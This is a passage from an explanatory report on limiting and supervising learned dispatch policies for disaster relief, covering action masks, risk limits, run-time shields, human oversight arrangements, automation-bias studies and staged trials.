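Robust training makes bad decisions rarer but doesn't rule them out, so designers can also set limits outside the reward. Some limits block a forbidden decision every time, while others only restrict how often it occurs over many emergencies. The evidence for both kinds comes from simulations, many of which involve robots, power grids or ambulances instead of relief trucks.

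### Action masks

An action mask checks every possible decision against a set of rules before the policy chooses. Any decision that fails gets a probability of zero:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{m(a)\, e^{z_a}}{\sum_b m(b)\, e^{z_b}}$$

Here $z_a$ is the network's raw output for decision a, and m(a) is 1 if the rules permit the decision and 0 if they forbid it. Suppose the raw outputs for Quay, Market and Cape are 0, 1 and 2. Without a mask, the truck goes to Cape with 67% probability. If the road to Cape is flooded, the mask removes that option, and the probabilities become 73% for Market and 27% for Quay.

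The mask in the Lido simulator takes its rules from Venice's emergency plan. Sano and colleagues list preconditions for each action, including these:

| Action | Main preconditions |
|---|---|
| Monitor | None |
| Deploy sandbags | A zone is exposed; crew budget remains |
| Close a road | The water at the junction is above the flood threshold |
| Open a shelter | The shelter is accessible and not yet open; crew budget remains |
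| Assisted evacuation | The zone still has to be evacuated; a passable path leads to a shelter; crew budget remains |

The rule for assisted evacuation shows a common weakness of masks. It requires a passable path at the time of the decision, but the evacuation takes an hour to have an effect, and the water may rise above 30 cm in that hour. A mask for relief trucks should check the forecast for each road at the time the truck will reach it, including on the return trip.

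A mask can remove most of the possible allocations. In the smallest problem that Milani and colleagues studied, the hub can send up to two, three and two units to its three locations, which gives 36 possible allocations. When the hub has only two units left, the mask leaves 10 of the 36, including sending nothing.

The fullest example of a mask in storm response is the repair-crew dispatcher in *Event-Driven Deep RL Dispatcher for Post-Storm Distribution System Restoration*, from January 2026. When a damage report arrives or a crew finishes a job, the program can rebuild the mask and ask for new assignments. The policy then sends each available crew to a damaged component, holds it in place or recalls it. The mask removes assignments that would overload a power line, break a switching rule or violate limits on crews' working time. The researchers trained the policy with PPO and a recurrent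 network, then tested it on 300 simulated hurricanes and floods on two standard model grids. These are the medians:

| Method | Energy not supplied | Delay for critical sites (95th percentile) | Travel | Computing time per replan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 28 MWh | 115 min | 410 km | 8 ms |
| Optimiser, re-solved with a two-hour look-ahead | 30 MWh | 120 min | 395 km | 30 s |
| Network trained to imitate a solver | 33 MWh | 130 min | 430 km | 2 ms |
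| Rule that considers travel time | 39 MWh | 160 min | 450 km | 3 ms |
| Rule that repairs the most valuable component first | 44 MWh | 175 min | 520 km | 2 ms |

The learned policy's lead over the optimiser is small compared with the variation between storms. The middle half of the results runs from 22 to 37 MWh for the policy and from 24 to 36 MWh for the optimiser. The policy's main advantage is speed, which matters little to a dispatcher who decides once an hour.

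All five methods used the same mask, so these results don't show how much the mask contributed. The study required zero safety violations, which a mask can guarantee in a simulator that follows the same rules as the mask. In the field, the mask would check the recorded state of each road, so a truck could still drive into a flood that nobody had reported.

### Cutting an allocation back to capacity

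A mask suits a policy that picks from a list of separate choices, but when the policy outputs amounts, the program can instead scale them down to fit a limit. In CoRe-MARL, a centre can ship at most a quarter of its ordinary daily demand each day, which is 6,773 pounds for the centre with a demand of 27,091 pounds. If the policy assigns 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000 pounds to three other centres, a total of 9,000, the simulator multiplies each shipment by 6,773/9,000, giving about 3,010, 2,258 and 1,505 pounds.

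Under the simulator formulas that Chowdhury and colleagues give, the other 2,227 pounds stay in the warehouse even if local residents are short of food, because the policy had assigned those pounds to shipping. A better design would offer the excess to local residents first.

Projection is a more general method. It replaces the policy's decision with the closest one that satisfies every limit:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{x \in F} \lVert x - a \rVert^2$$

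Here a is the policy's decision and F is the set of permitted decisions. In the same example, projection takes 742 pounds from each shipment, which leaves about 3,258, 2,258 and 1,258 pounds. Neither method accounts for what each shipment contains. If the smallest shipment holds insulin, the proportional cut leaves a quarter of it behind and projection leaves more than a third, unless the designers give that shipment a higher weight. *A Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning Framework for Constrained Urban EV Dispatch* (2026) computes the projection with an optimiser, so that decisions for a fleet of electric taxis stay within the limits of batteries, charging stations and the power grid.

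Correction can also weaken training. If the simulator always trims impossible orders to possible ones, training does little to discourage the policy from producing them. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) is a set of nine planning problems, such as stock control and power scheduling. Its production-scheduling tasks address this by penalizing the distance between the original decision and the corrected one. The paper found that current methods could handle some of the nine problems but had fundamental limitations on others.

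### Limits on the average

Some harms depend on chance, so no mask can exclude them completely. Constrained training sets a limit on how much harm the policy may cause on average:

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

$J_R$ is the expected total reward. $J_C$ is the expected total of a separate cost, such as the number of stranded trucks per emergency, and $d$ is the limit on $J_C$. An agency can discuss a limit of one stranded truck per 100 emergencies much more easily than a penalty of 17 points.

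The usual method turns the limit into a penalty and lets the training program find its size. The combined objective is called the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of harm. The policy trains to maximise the Lagrangian at the current price, and the program then adjusts the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \beta\,(\hat J_C - d)\bigr)$$

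Here $\hat J_C$ is the average cost measured in recent episodes and β is a step size. The multiplier rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems* (2026) describes the same approach for networks that build routes, but its penalty also counts the stops where the route breaks a rule.

Suppose a low road adds 0.5 to the expected reward but strands an average of 0.03 trucks per run. With the limit d at 0.01 and the step size β at 100, each update adds 2 to the penalty per stranded truck while the policy uses the low road. After nine updates from zero, the penalty per truck is 18 and the expected penalty per run is 0.54, which exceeds the 0.5 gain, so the policy switches to the high road. No trucks are stranded there, so the penalty per truck falls by 1 at each update. After two updates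 it is 16, the expected penalty for using the low road is 0.48, and the policy switches back.

The cycle then repeats, with two rounds on the high road for each round on the low one, and averages exactly 0.01 stranded trucks per run. But if training stops during a low-road round, the agency installs a policy that strands three times as many trucks as the limit allows. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such oscillation as a widely recognised problem even with a single multiplier. Engineers can dampen it with a controller that also responds to how fast the violation is changing. Even then, they should measure how many trucks the final policy strands in new runs, because the training average may come from a mixture of policies.

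### Ten trucks at once

A limit on the average has a more serious weakness, which better training cannot fix. A policy that strands one truck in every 100 runs loses 0.01 trucks per run. So does a policy that loses ten trucks together once in 1,000 runs, which could wipe out an agency's fleet in the middle of a disaster. The table compares the two policies on several measures:

| Measure | One truck, once in 100 runs | Ten trucks, once in 1,000 runs |
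|---|---|---|
| Average trucks lost per run | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance of losing any truck | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of losing more than two | 0 | 0.1% |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of runs | 1 | 1 |
| Average loss in the worst 0.1% of runs | 1 | 10 |

A probability limit restricts how often the total cost C of a run may exceed a threshold:

$$P(C \le d) \ge 1 - \delta$$

If the agency allows at most 0.05% of runs to lose more than two trucks, the second policy fails. But a limit on the chance of losing any truck would favour that policy, because it loses trucks in fewer runs. A probability limit also does not measure how far a run exceeds the threshold, so losing three trucks counts the same as losing thirty.

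A tail-risk limit caps the average loss over the worst outcomes, which is the conditional value at risk used earlier to compare policies. It accounts for the size of the loss only if the tail is narrow enough. In the worst 1% of runs under the second policy, one run in ten is a disaster and the other nine have no losses, so the average is still one truck, the same as under the first policy. The averages differ only when the tail is narrowed to the worst 0.1% of runs.

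Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the gap between average and worst-case cost in simulated robots with a cost budget of 25 per episode. On one task, a policy averaged 20, within the budget, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 204. They also tested five standard constrained training methods on three navigation tasks. The worst tenth of episodes averaged 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget, although most of those policies also exceeded the budget on average.

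Limiting the tail during training did not always help. On navigation tasks with many hazards, Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter limits, and the reward collapsed before the worst tenth of episodes came within budget. On most tasks where robots had to run within a speed limit, at least one method kept the tail within budget and still earned a high reward. They suggest that tail limits work when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful, though in their tests this difference coincided with the type of task. If every road to a district crosses low ground, a policy trained under a stricter limit may learn to abandon the district, and boats, drones or an earlier delivery would help more.

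The probability of a rare disaster is also hard to estimate. If a disaster occurs on average once in 1,000 runs, there is about a 90% chance that 100 test runs will miss it, and it takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that estimates based on counting violations or averaging the worst outcomes break down when violations are very rare. Its own estimator stays stable when costs are frequent, but trucks are rarely stranded. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) uses extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large events, to extrapolate from less extreme losses. That could work for delays that gradually lengthen, but ordinary delays contain little information about a bridge collapse.

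Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, calculate the chance of a violation step by step instead of waiting for it to occur. Their method keeps track of the remaining safety budget b. Leaving out the discounting and rounding, the chance q of overspending it is

$$q(s, b) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\; q\bigl(s',\, b - c(s,a)\bigr)$$

where c is the cost of action a, and q is 1 once the budget is negative. With a budget of two trucks, a policy that has already lost one can take fewer risks for the rest of the emergency. The method estimates P from simulator samples and assumes the worst values consistent with them, so it tends to overstate the danger. Its guarantee requires a list of possible situations short enough to sample each one, and it holds only for the simulator that supplied the samples.

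Tail limits can also make replanning inconsistent. *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025), a study of routes for planetary rovers, notes that conditional value at risk is not time-consistent. The same criterion can favour one plan at dawn and another at noon even if nothing unexpected happened in between. A dispatcher who replans every hour can more easily apply a budget that carries over from one decision to the next.

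### A flooded road and five crossings

A run-time filter, often called a shield, estimates the risk of each decision while the policy is in use and blocks those above a threshold. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program computes the risk of every action in a small simulated grid world with slippery ground and lava, then blocks actions whose risk exceeds 0.01 or 0.001. The agent learned to keep its distance from the lava, whereas an agent without the shield kept falling in throughout training.

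For a truck, the filter needs the chance that a road is closed. Suppose a road counts as closed at 30 cm of water, the forecast depth is 22 cm, and the forecast error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 cm. The chance that the road is closed is

$$P(\text{closed}) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{30 - 22}{6}\right) \approx 9\%$$

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below the given value. A mask that compares only the forecast with the limit would permit this crossing. If a route has five such crossings with independent errors, the chance that at least one is closed is 1 − 0.91⁵, or about 38%.

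Keeping the risk of each crossing at 1% requires a forecast at least 2.33 standard deviations below the limit, which means a depth of 16 cm or less. Waiting can also help. If the standard deviation shrinks to 2 cm an hour before the crossing and the forecast is still 22 cm, the chance of closure drops to about 3 in 100,000. On a coast where the standard deviation is 30 cm, the forecast water level would have to be at least 40 cm below the road surface, and the filter would close many roads that stay dry.

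With a 1% limit on the risk at each crossing, the chance of meeting at least one closed road over 20 independent crossings can reach 18%. *Constrained Federated Reinforcement Learning for Secure Offloading in Vehicular Edge Computing* (2026) makes the general point that a filter on single steps cannot enforce a statistical limit on a whole run. Dividing the allowed risk between the crossings does limit the total. For a total risk of at most 1% over five crossings, each may have a risk of 0.2%, which requires a forecast depth of about 12.7 cm or less. The 1% limit on total risk then holds whether or not the errors are independent.

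Errors in surge forecasts are correlated across roads. If the storm comes ashore closer or is stronger than forecast, the water rises higher on every road along that part of the coast. The simulator for the repair-crew dispatcher includes a similar effect for floods from rain and rivers, where the correlation between depth errors at two places falls exponentially with distance. If the correlation length were 10 km, the errors on two roads 7 km apart would have a correlation of about 0.5, but a surge can affect a much longer stretch of coast.

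The table shows what correlation does to five roads that each have a 9% chance of being closed:

| Correlation between errors | At least one road closed | All five closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 0.0006% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 9% | 9% |

The average number of closed roads is 0.46 in every row. Correlated errors help a single truck that must cross all five roads, because all five are open more often, but they hurt an agency that sends five trucks over five different roads and relies on most of them getting through. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that all five roads are closed is nearly 800 times as high as with independent errors. A detour over another low road also offers less protection than it appears to, because that road is more likely to be closed at the same time.

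A filter should therefore test the whole plan against complete simulated storms and count the trucks lost in each, instead of adding up separate risks for each road. It should also use reports from the field, because with a correlation of 0.5, finding one road closed by deeper water than forecast raises the chance that the next is closed too from 9% to 31%. A simpler safeguard is to limit how many trucks may be on low roads at the same time. If the limit is two, a surge can strand at most two trucks on those roads, however wrong the forecast is.

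The 1% threshold also shouldn't apply equally to every kind of failure. A driver who finds water across a road in daylight can usually turn back, and the reward can account for the lost time. The limits should be strictest where a truck could be trapped, such as on a causeway that may flood at both ends.

### A floor for donor counties

Residents of a county that gives supplies away also need protection. Chowdhury and colleagues, for example, recommend limiting how much service a donor county can lose.

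The simplest floor requires a centre to reserve enough stock to meet a fixed share of the day's demand. A centre with 9,000 pounds of food, a demand of 10,000 pounds and a floor of 80% must keep 8,000 pounds, so it can ship at most 1,000. The rule must also require the centre to hand out those 8,000 pounds, because otherwise the policy could keep them in storage.

A floor for one day can still leave residents short the next, as the sharing rules did in Lee County. Looking two days ahead, the most a centre may ship is

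$$x \le \max\bigl(0,\; V - fD_1 - \max(0,\; fD_2 - S_2)\bigr)$$

where V is today's stock, f is the floor, $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the demands today and tomorrow, and $S_2$ is tomorrow's expected delivery. If tomorrow's demand is also 10,000 pounds and 6,000 are due to arrive, the centre must save another 2,000 and can't ship anything today. If deliveries are unreliable, $S_2$ should be a cautious estimate.

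Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Situational-Constrained Sequential Resources Allocation via Reinforcement Learning*, train policies under if-then rules, such as "if region A receives more than a certain amount, region B must receive a minimum". They tested their method in simulations of medical supplies in Beijing and pesticide spraying in Canada. A similar rule for donors could require any centre that ships supplies to meet at least 80% of its own demand. A policy can satisfy this rule by never shipping, so the reward must also encourage sharing. The rules apply to expected allocations, so a donor could still fall below 80% on some days. A hard cap on shipments protects the donor's reserved stock every day.

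A fixed floor can do harm when every centre is short of supplies. If five centres can meet 70% of demand and the sixth only 10%, an 80% floor stops all transfers to the sixth. The agency could set a lower floor for such cases, perhaps 60% whenever another centre is below 30%. In the Ian case, an 80% floor would have restricted the learned policy, which left Lee with 76.6% on average. Chowdhury and colleagues didn't test how much of Charlotte County's improvement would have remained under such a floor.

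### When no permitted action remains

A mask with enough rules may eventually forbid every action. The softmax then divides zero by zero, and the software crashes or returns a meaningless result. Designers can prevent this by always including a fallback action. On the Lido, "monitor" is always permitted, and the repair-crew dispatcher has "hold" and "return" among its actions.

Telling a truck to wait is a safe fallback only if the truck is somewhere safe. On a causeway with rising water, waiting may be more dangerous than driving on. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) applies its filter only within a set of situations certified as safe, and ends or resets the simulated run outside that set. A real relief operation can't be reset, so the filter has to act earlier. It should allow a truck onto a low road only if the truck can still reach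 high ground under a cautious forecast.

Some deadlocks come from rules that the agency can relax. Sello, Adeliyi and Hanslo (2026), in *CARRS*, built a search program that finds routes for ambulances, fire engines and police cars, and tested it on South African road maps with simulated traffic. The program never relaxes physical limits. If the other rules block every route, it relaxes them in stages and adds a penalty for each violation. Routes followed between 90% and 100% of the rules. The violations involved fire engines' access to tunnels during severe blockages. If someone records a tunnel's height limit as a rule that can be relaxed, the program could send a fire engine into a tunnel too low for it.

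An agency could relax delivery hours first and donor-set minimums next, but never the water-depth limit that keeps trucks from losing control. It should decide that order before the storm, when nobody is waiting for water. If no plan meets even the relaxed constraints, the software should report that it has no answer, as Lu and Yi's algorithm does by returning "UNRESOLVED" when it cannot certify any policy. A human dispatcher then decides, and may know of a boat or a road missing from the software's records.

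## How people supervise a dispatch policy

A dispatcher can take over from the software only if someone has followed the operation closely enough to know what is going on. Relief agencies have little practice at supervising a learned policy, because their current AI tools produce maps and people decide where the supplies go.

### AI tools in relief operations today

After Hurricane Helene in 2024, the US Army mapped road closures, mobile-phone outages and supply needs with its Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon had adopted to find battlefield targets. Responders used the map to decide where to send medical supplies and how many truckloads of water an area needed, according to Military Times' *How the Army is using AI during Hurricane Helene relief* (2024). Analysts added context to the data before passing it to decision-makers, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military deploys Maven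 Smart System for Hurricane Helene disaster response*. Officials declined to give any measures of success. According to an Army War College podcast (2026), this was Maven's first use on an unclassified network, which gave everyone involved the same live picture.

CLARKE, a tool from Texas A&M University, grades damage to buildings and roads from drone images. According to Texas A&M (2026), it takes minutes instead of 18 to 24 hours and helps crews find routes around damaged roads. Responders used it after Hurricanes Debby and Helene, and 125 people from 63 agencies have trained on it. Before using CLARKE to route a truck, a dispatcher would need to know how often it shows a blocked road as open.

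The UN projects that Geo News described in July 2026 divide the work in a similar way. One, Disha, uses anonymised phone data to find where people have fled and satellite images to find damaged buildings. The World Food Programme is preparing an amphibious truck that a person in a control room can steer through the last and most dangerous stretch of a journey. Engineers have tested it in Germany and plan field tests in Uganda in 2028. They could make it fully autonomous, but the project's coordinator insists on human control because there may be no road and desperate crowds may surround the truck.

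In all these cases a person makes the decision but may have no other source to check the map against. If the map shows a flooded road as open, that person may send the truck down it.

### Three ways to share control

A learned dispatch policy would choose which deliveries to make. An agency can let it advise, let it act unless someone objects, or let it act freely within set limits.

| Arrangement | What the supervisor must see | Time to decide | If communications fail |
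|---|---|---|---|
| The policy advises | The proposed delivery, the next-best option, and the age of the data behind them | Until the truck has to leave | Dispatchers go back to a simple rule |
| The policy acts unless stopped | Every pending order, and which district would go without | A fixed window, such as ten minutes | The software holds all new orders |
| The policy acts within limits | Stocks, longest waits, trucks on low roads, and how close each is to its limit | None for a single order; perhaps an hour to change a limit | The policy continues under stricter limits |

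Flooding on the road may give a supervisor less time to decide than the agency's rules allow. Suppose Cape is 40 km away, trucks average 30 km/h, and the low road there is expected to flood at 18:00. Ignoring unloading time, a truck must leave by 15:20 to get back before the flood. If the forecast arrives at 15:00, the supervisor has 20 minutes to decide. In Sano and colleagues' Lido simulator, sandbags take an hour to have an effect, so a forecast of flooding in 90 minutes leaves 30 minutes to decide.

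The number of orders can be a tighter constraint. If forty trucks each need a new order every two hours, one supervisor has to check 20 orders an hour, or one every three minutes. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), physicians in a simulated hospital ward took an estimated seven minutes to assess a patient and an AI recommendation. At that pace, 20 orders an hour would take three supervisors, and a fleet of 200 trucks would take twelve. A trained policy's speed is most useful with hundreds of vehicles, but checking every order is also hardest at that scale.

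Letting the policy act unless a supervisor stops it is risky when communications fail, because silence could mean that the supervisor agrees or has lost the connection. The software should therefore release an order only if the supervisor's screen has confirmed its connection within the last minute or so. Drivers also need a standing instruction, such as to finish the current delivery if the road is still dry and then return to high ground.

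A policy that acts within limits can keep working through an outage, but its data get older. The agency could allow trucks onto low roads for up to an hour after the last water-level report and restrict them to high roads after that.

Supervisors also have other work to do. For *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026), Wilson, Roach and colleagues observed the desk that sends critical-care teams to emergencies across Wales. Two people on 12-hour shifts monitor nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day and send teams to about 15. Most of their communication is with each other, and much of it consists of unrequested updates. Frequent approval requests would interrupt that exchange. The researchers concluded that AI could help most, and least obtrusively, at the first of the desk's three decision steps. A relief agency might likewise start with software that identifies districts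 in trouble and leave the choice of truck to the dispatcher.

### How often people catch bad advice

The closest experiments come from medicine and ambulance dispatch. Festor and colleagues tested something much like the second arrangement by asking 38 intensive-care physicians whether they would stop a recommended drug dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, in the style of a reinforcement learning tool, and made a third of them unsafe.

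The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe doses, or 92% counting the cases where they asked for a second opinion. They also stopped 29% of the safe doses. If a dispatch policy gave 1,000 orders, 50 of them unsafe, supervisors who stopped orders at the same 83% and 29% rates would stop about 42 unsafe orders and 276 safe ones. About eight unsafe orders would go through, and nearly nine in ten stops would delay a safe delivery.

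Dispatchers in a surge may do worse than the physicians, who had no time pressure and were shown unsafe doses that were extreme. The physicians had also heard that nobody had yet tested the tool on new patients, which may have made them more careful. Eye-tracking of 19 of them showed that they looked longer at the AI screen when the advice was unsafe, but didn't spend more time on the explanations. They also didn't look back at the patient's chart to find out what was wrong. Adding an explanation to a dispatcher's screen may therefore do little to catch bad orders.

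People can miss far more errors once they trust a system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. A dispatch policy that works well for the first two days of a surge could build similar trust just before conditions change.

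Training does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, all 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included judging AI output critically. Wrong advice in three of six cases still lowered their diagnostic scores by 14 percentage points. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

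Time pressure seems to make the errors people make after wrong advice larger. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with AI advice. The experts did better overall with the advice, but in about 7% of cases they abandoned a correct judgement because the advice was wrong. A time limit did not make this more frequent, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. Earlier studies disagree on whether people in a hurry rely more on automation or less.

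This task resembles relief allocation because the answer is an amount. Researchers measure the influence of advice on an amount with the *weight of advice*:

$$w = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

Here I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final answer. If a dispatcher plans to send 12,000 litres of water to Cape, the policy recommends 4,000 and the dispatcher settles on 8,000, the weight is 0.5. If 12,000 was right, Cape's 1,500 residents lose nearly a day's water, even though the dispatcher never accepted the recommendation. Rosbach and colleagues found that AI advice influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and more so under time pressure.

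Some laboratory results probably exaggerate the danger of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies but not in four others. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. Where experts did something close to their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent. Dispatchers who know the district and the drivers should therefore show less bias than online workers, but their expertise may not fully protect them, since the radiologists were experts too.

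The design of the screen also affects how often dispatchers correct the policy's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. If approving a delivery takes one click and changing it requires filling out a form, tired dispatchers will approve more bad deliveries.

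### Overrides that made results worse

Stopping the machine too often also does harm, and the best evidence comes from real dispatch. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at two Swedish ambulance centres. The trial covered 1,245 situations in which several low-priority patients were waiting for one ambulance. In a randomly chosen half of them, software marked the patient at highest risk, and the dispatcher decided after talking to the nurses. A choice counted as correct if the ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs turned out to be the worst, or tied for the worst.

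| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 55.7% |
| Dispatchers without the software | 62.5% |
| Dispatchers with the software | 68.3% |
| Software when confident, dispatchers otherwise (estimate) | 71.8% |
| Software every time (estimate) | 72.2% |

Dispatchers chose a different patient from the one marked in 19.1% of cases. Following the software every time would have raised overall accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, so in those cases its choice would have been correct about 20 percentage points more often than theirs. The median time from comparing the patients to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with the software and 202 seconds without it.

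The main result was barely statistically significant, and the researchers estimated the effect of the overrides after the trial. More importantly for relief work, dispatchers left out any case in which the patients' locations or conditions at the scene should affect the decision. This removed many of the cases where a person is most likely to have information the software lacks. After a surge, for example, a driver might call in a washed-out bridge, and a policy with no record of the call could wrongly send the next truck there.

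An agency could therefore ask dispatchers whether they are overriding an order because they have new information or because they judge the same information differently. Overrides based on new information should take effect immediately, and the software should pass that information on to every other order that uses the road. A quick check by a colleague is reasonable for overrides based on a different judgement, since the Swedish trial gives most reason to doubt those. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues found something similar in two field experiments at Zalando, an online retailer whose managers can override its pricing algorithm. The overrides could reduce profits, especially those that looked poor in advance.

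Ignoring good advice can also make a tool useless. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that alerted emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen to possible cardiac arrests. The alerts made no measurable difference, which Spangler and colleagues attribute to staff not acting on them. Warnings about automation bias could lead people to ignore good advice more often. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that European oversight rules may lead developers to encourage supervisors to overcorrect.

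### A rule engine beside the policy

Supervisors who cannot check every order need a way to tell which ones deserve attention. The software's confidence did not help dispatchers do this in Sweden. They followed its high-confidence and low-confidence choices about equally often (81.7% and 80.3%), although the high-confidence choices would have been correct more often (78.5% compared with 67.4%).

An outside opinion may work better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, showed some of 72 physicians a traffic light beside each ChatGPT recommendation, coloured according to the average accuracy rating from three other language models. These physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy figure, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations. The trial tested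 the two aids only in combination, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the traffic light.

Sano and colleagues propose a different kind of second opinion for Venice. They would run a rule engine alongside the learned policy. This program would contain the discretionary part of the emergency plan as rules anyone can audit clause by clause, but nobody has written these rules yet. When the policy and the rule engine agree, the researchers would treat the recommendation as consistent and explainable. When they disagree, either the rules can't handle the situation or the policy is wrong, and the duty officer should review the case. A language model would help explain the disagreement.

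This is a sensible way to direct attention, but the policy and the rule can agree and both be wrong. In the Lido simulator, both take their water levels and forecasts from the same gauge. Suppose that gauge sticks at 90 cm while the water rises to 140 cm. The best rule tested deploys sandbags when the forecast reaches 120 cm, so it would do nothing. The policy would probably do nothing either, and the officer would see them agree while the streets flood. The mandatory alert at 110 cm would also fail if its forecast came from the same readings.

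In an invented example, the policy and the rule each choose between two actions, and each is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25% of decisions. If a faulty gauge makes both wrong at once in 2% of decisions, and their remaining errors are independent, both are wrong in about 2.1% of decisions, although each is still wrong 5% of the time overall.

| | Independent errors | Shared gauge fault |
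|---|---|---|
| The two disagree | 9.5% | 5.8% |
| The policy's errors that no disagreement reveals | 5% | 42% |
| Chance of error when they agree | 0.3% | 2.2% |

With the shared fault, the officer gets fewer alerts and misses eight times as many of the policy's errors. The agency can reduce this risk by giving the rule engine a different data source, such as a second gauge or reports from drivers. A separate check should also look for readings that stop changing during a storm, because a stuck gauge misleads any person or system that relies on it.

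Disagreement between the policy and the rule is a useful signal only if it is fairly rare. On the Lido, the two nearly always had the same outcome, so an officer would have seen few disagreements that mattered. In the Hurricane Ian simulation, the learned policy shipped far more between centres than the equal-sharing rule did. The two would probably disagree every day, often because the policy was doing what its designers had trained it to do. If the software raised an alert for every difference, dispatchers would soon learn to ignore alerts. It could instead compare the consequences of the two plans and alert a dispatcher only if, say, the number of people going without water overnight differed by more than 500.

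The agency must also choose what happens if nobody answers the alert. The safest default is usually the action that is easier to undo. A crew can remove sandbags that turn out to be unnecessary, but homes can flood if the crew never places them. Likewise, a truck waiting on high ground can still leave later.

### Residents' trust and the right to object

A delivery helps only if people accept it. Balepur, Pei and Sundaram (2025), in *Do You Trust the Process?*, cite a finding that citizens see algorithmic decision-makers as less competent, honest and benevolent than human ones. They then simulated a village of 15 households in which an aid organisation uses a learned policy (trained with DDPG) to distribute a resource over 25 rounds. Each household accepts its share with a probability equal to its trust τ, which changes after every round:

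$$\tau' = 0.5\,\tau + 0.5\,\bigl[\,0.8\,u + 0.2\,(1 - G)\,\bigr]$$

Here u is the average quality of service the household has received, from 0 to 1, and G is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, among the household and its neighbours. If a household has a trust of 0.6, a service quality of 0.1 and a local Gini coefficient of 0.5, its trust drops to 0.39 after one round, and it goes from probably accepting a delivery to probably refusing the next one.

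When the organisation cared mainly about saving resources, its policy scored well on the organisation's objective, but residents lost trust. A policy that also learned from refusals usually treated households more fairly and kept more of their trust, but it scored lower on that objective. An outside quota that penalised the organisation for serving fewer than half the households improved fairness and trust when the organisation put at least as much weight on service as on saving, but lowered both when the organisation cared mostly about saving.

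These results show what could happen, but they are weak evidence about real communities because the researchers assigned trust at random and chose the numbers in the formula themselves. With one unit to share among 15 households, average service quality cannot exceed 0.067, so average trust cannot settle above about 0.25 even with an equal split. In the model, scarcity alone keeps trust low, and the organisation cannot explain why supplies are short.

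Refusals can affect later decisions in relief distribution. If residents stop coming to a distribution point because they distrust it, recorded demand falls. A policy trained on that data would then send less, giving residents another reason for distrust. Staff should ask why people have stopped coming before adding the lower figure to the system.

People also need a way to object in time to change a delivery. Site managers, local officials and residents often know when the records are wrong, for example when many people in need have never registered. A dispatcher should be able to correct the records before the next truck leaves. Officials took four months to settle the snack-box dispute in Puerto Rico, which would be far too long here. Drivers should be able to refuse a road they consider unsafe without waiting for approval.

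The agency's leaders should answer objections to the priorities. If Market's residents think it unfair that Cape comes first, the leaders should publish the reasons in terms residents can check, such as the hours since each district's last delivery. A dispatcher should not immediately rewrite the reward formula. A donor county should be able to object before its supplies leave.

Supervision works better in places with a phone signal. People in a district that has lost its network cannot report problems, so supervisors should treat an hour or two without any reports as a reason to send someone there.

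## Trials and legal duties before operational use

An agency can test a dispatch policy in six stages before relying on it. In the first four, the policy has no effect on real deliveries. In the fifth, it advises dispatchers during a real operation, and in the sixth, it directs a few trucks itself. The agency should decide beforehand which results would end the process, as Sano and colleagues did with their pass criterion in Venice. The table lists a suggested stopping result for each stage.

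| Trial | Result that should stop the process |
|---|---|
| Replay of past storms | In any held-out storm, a district waits over 12 hours longer than under the simple rule |
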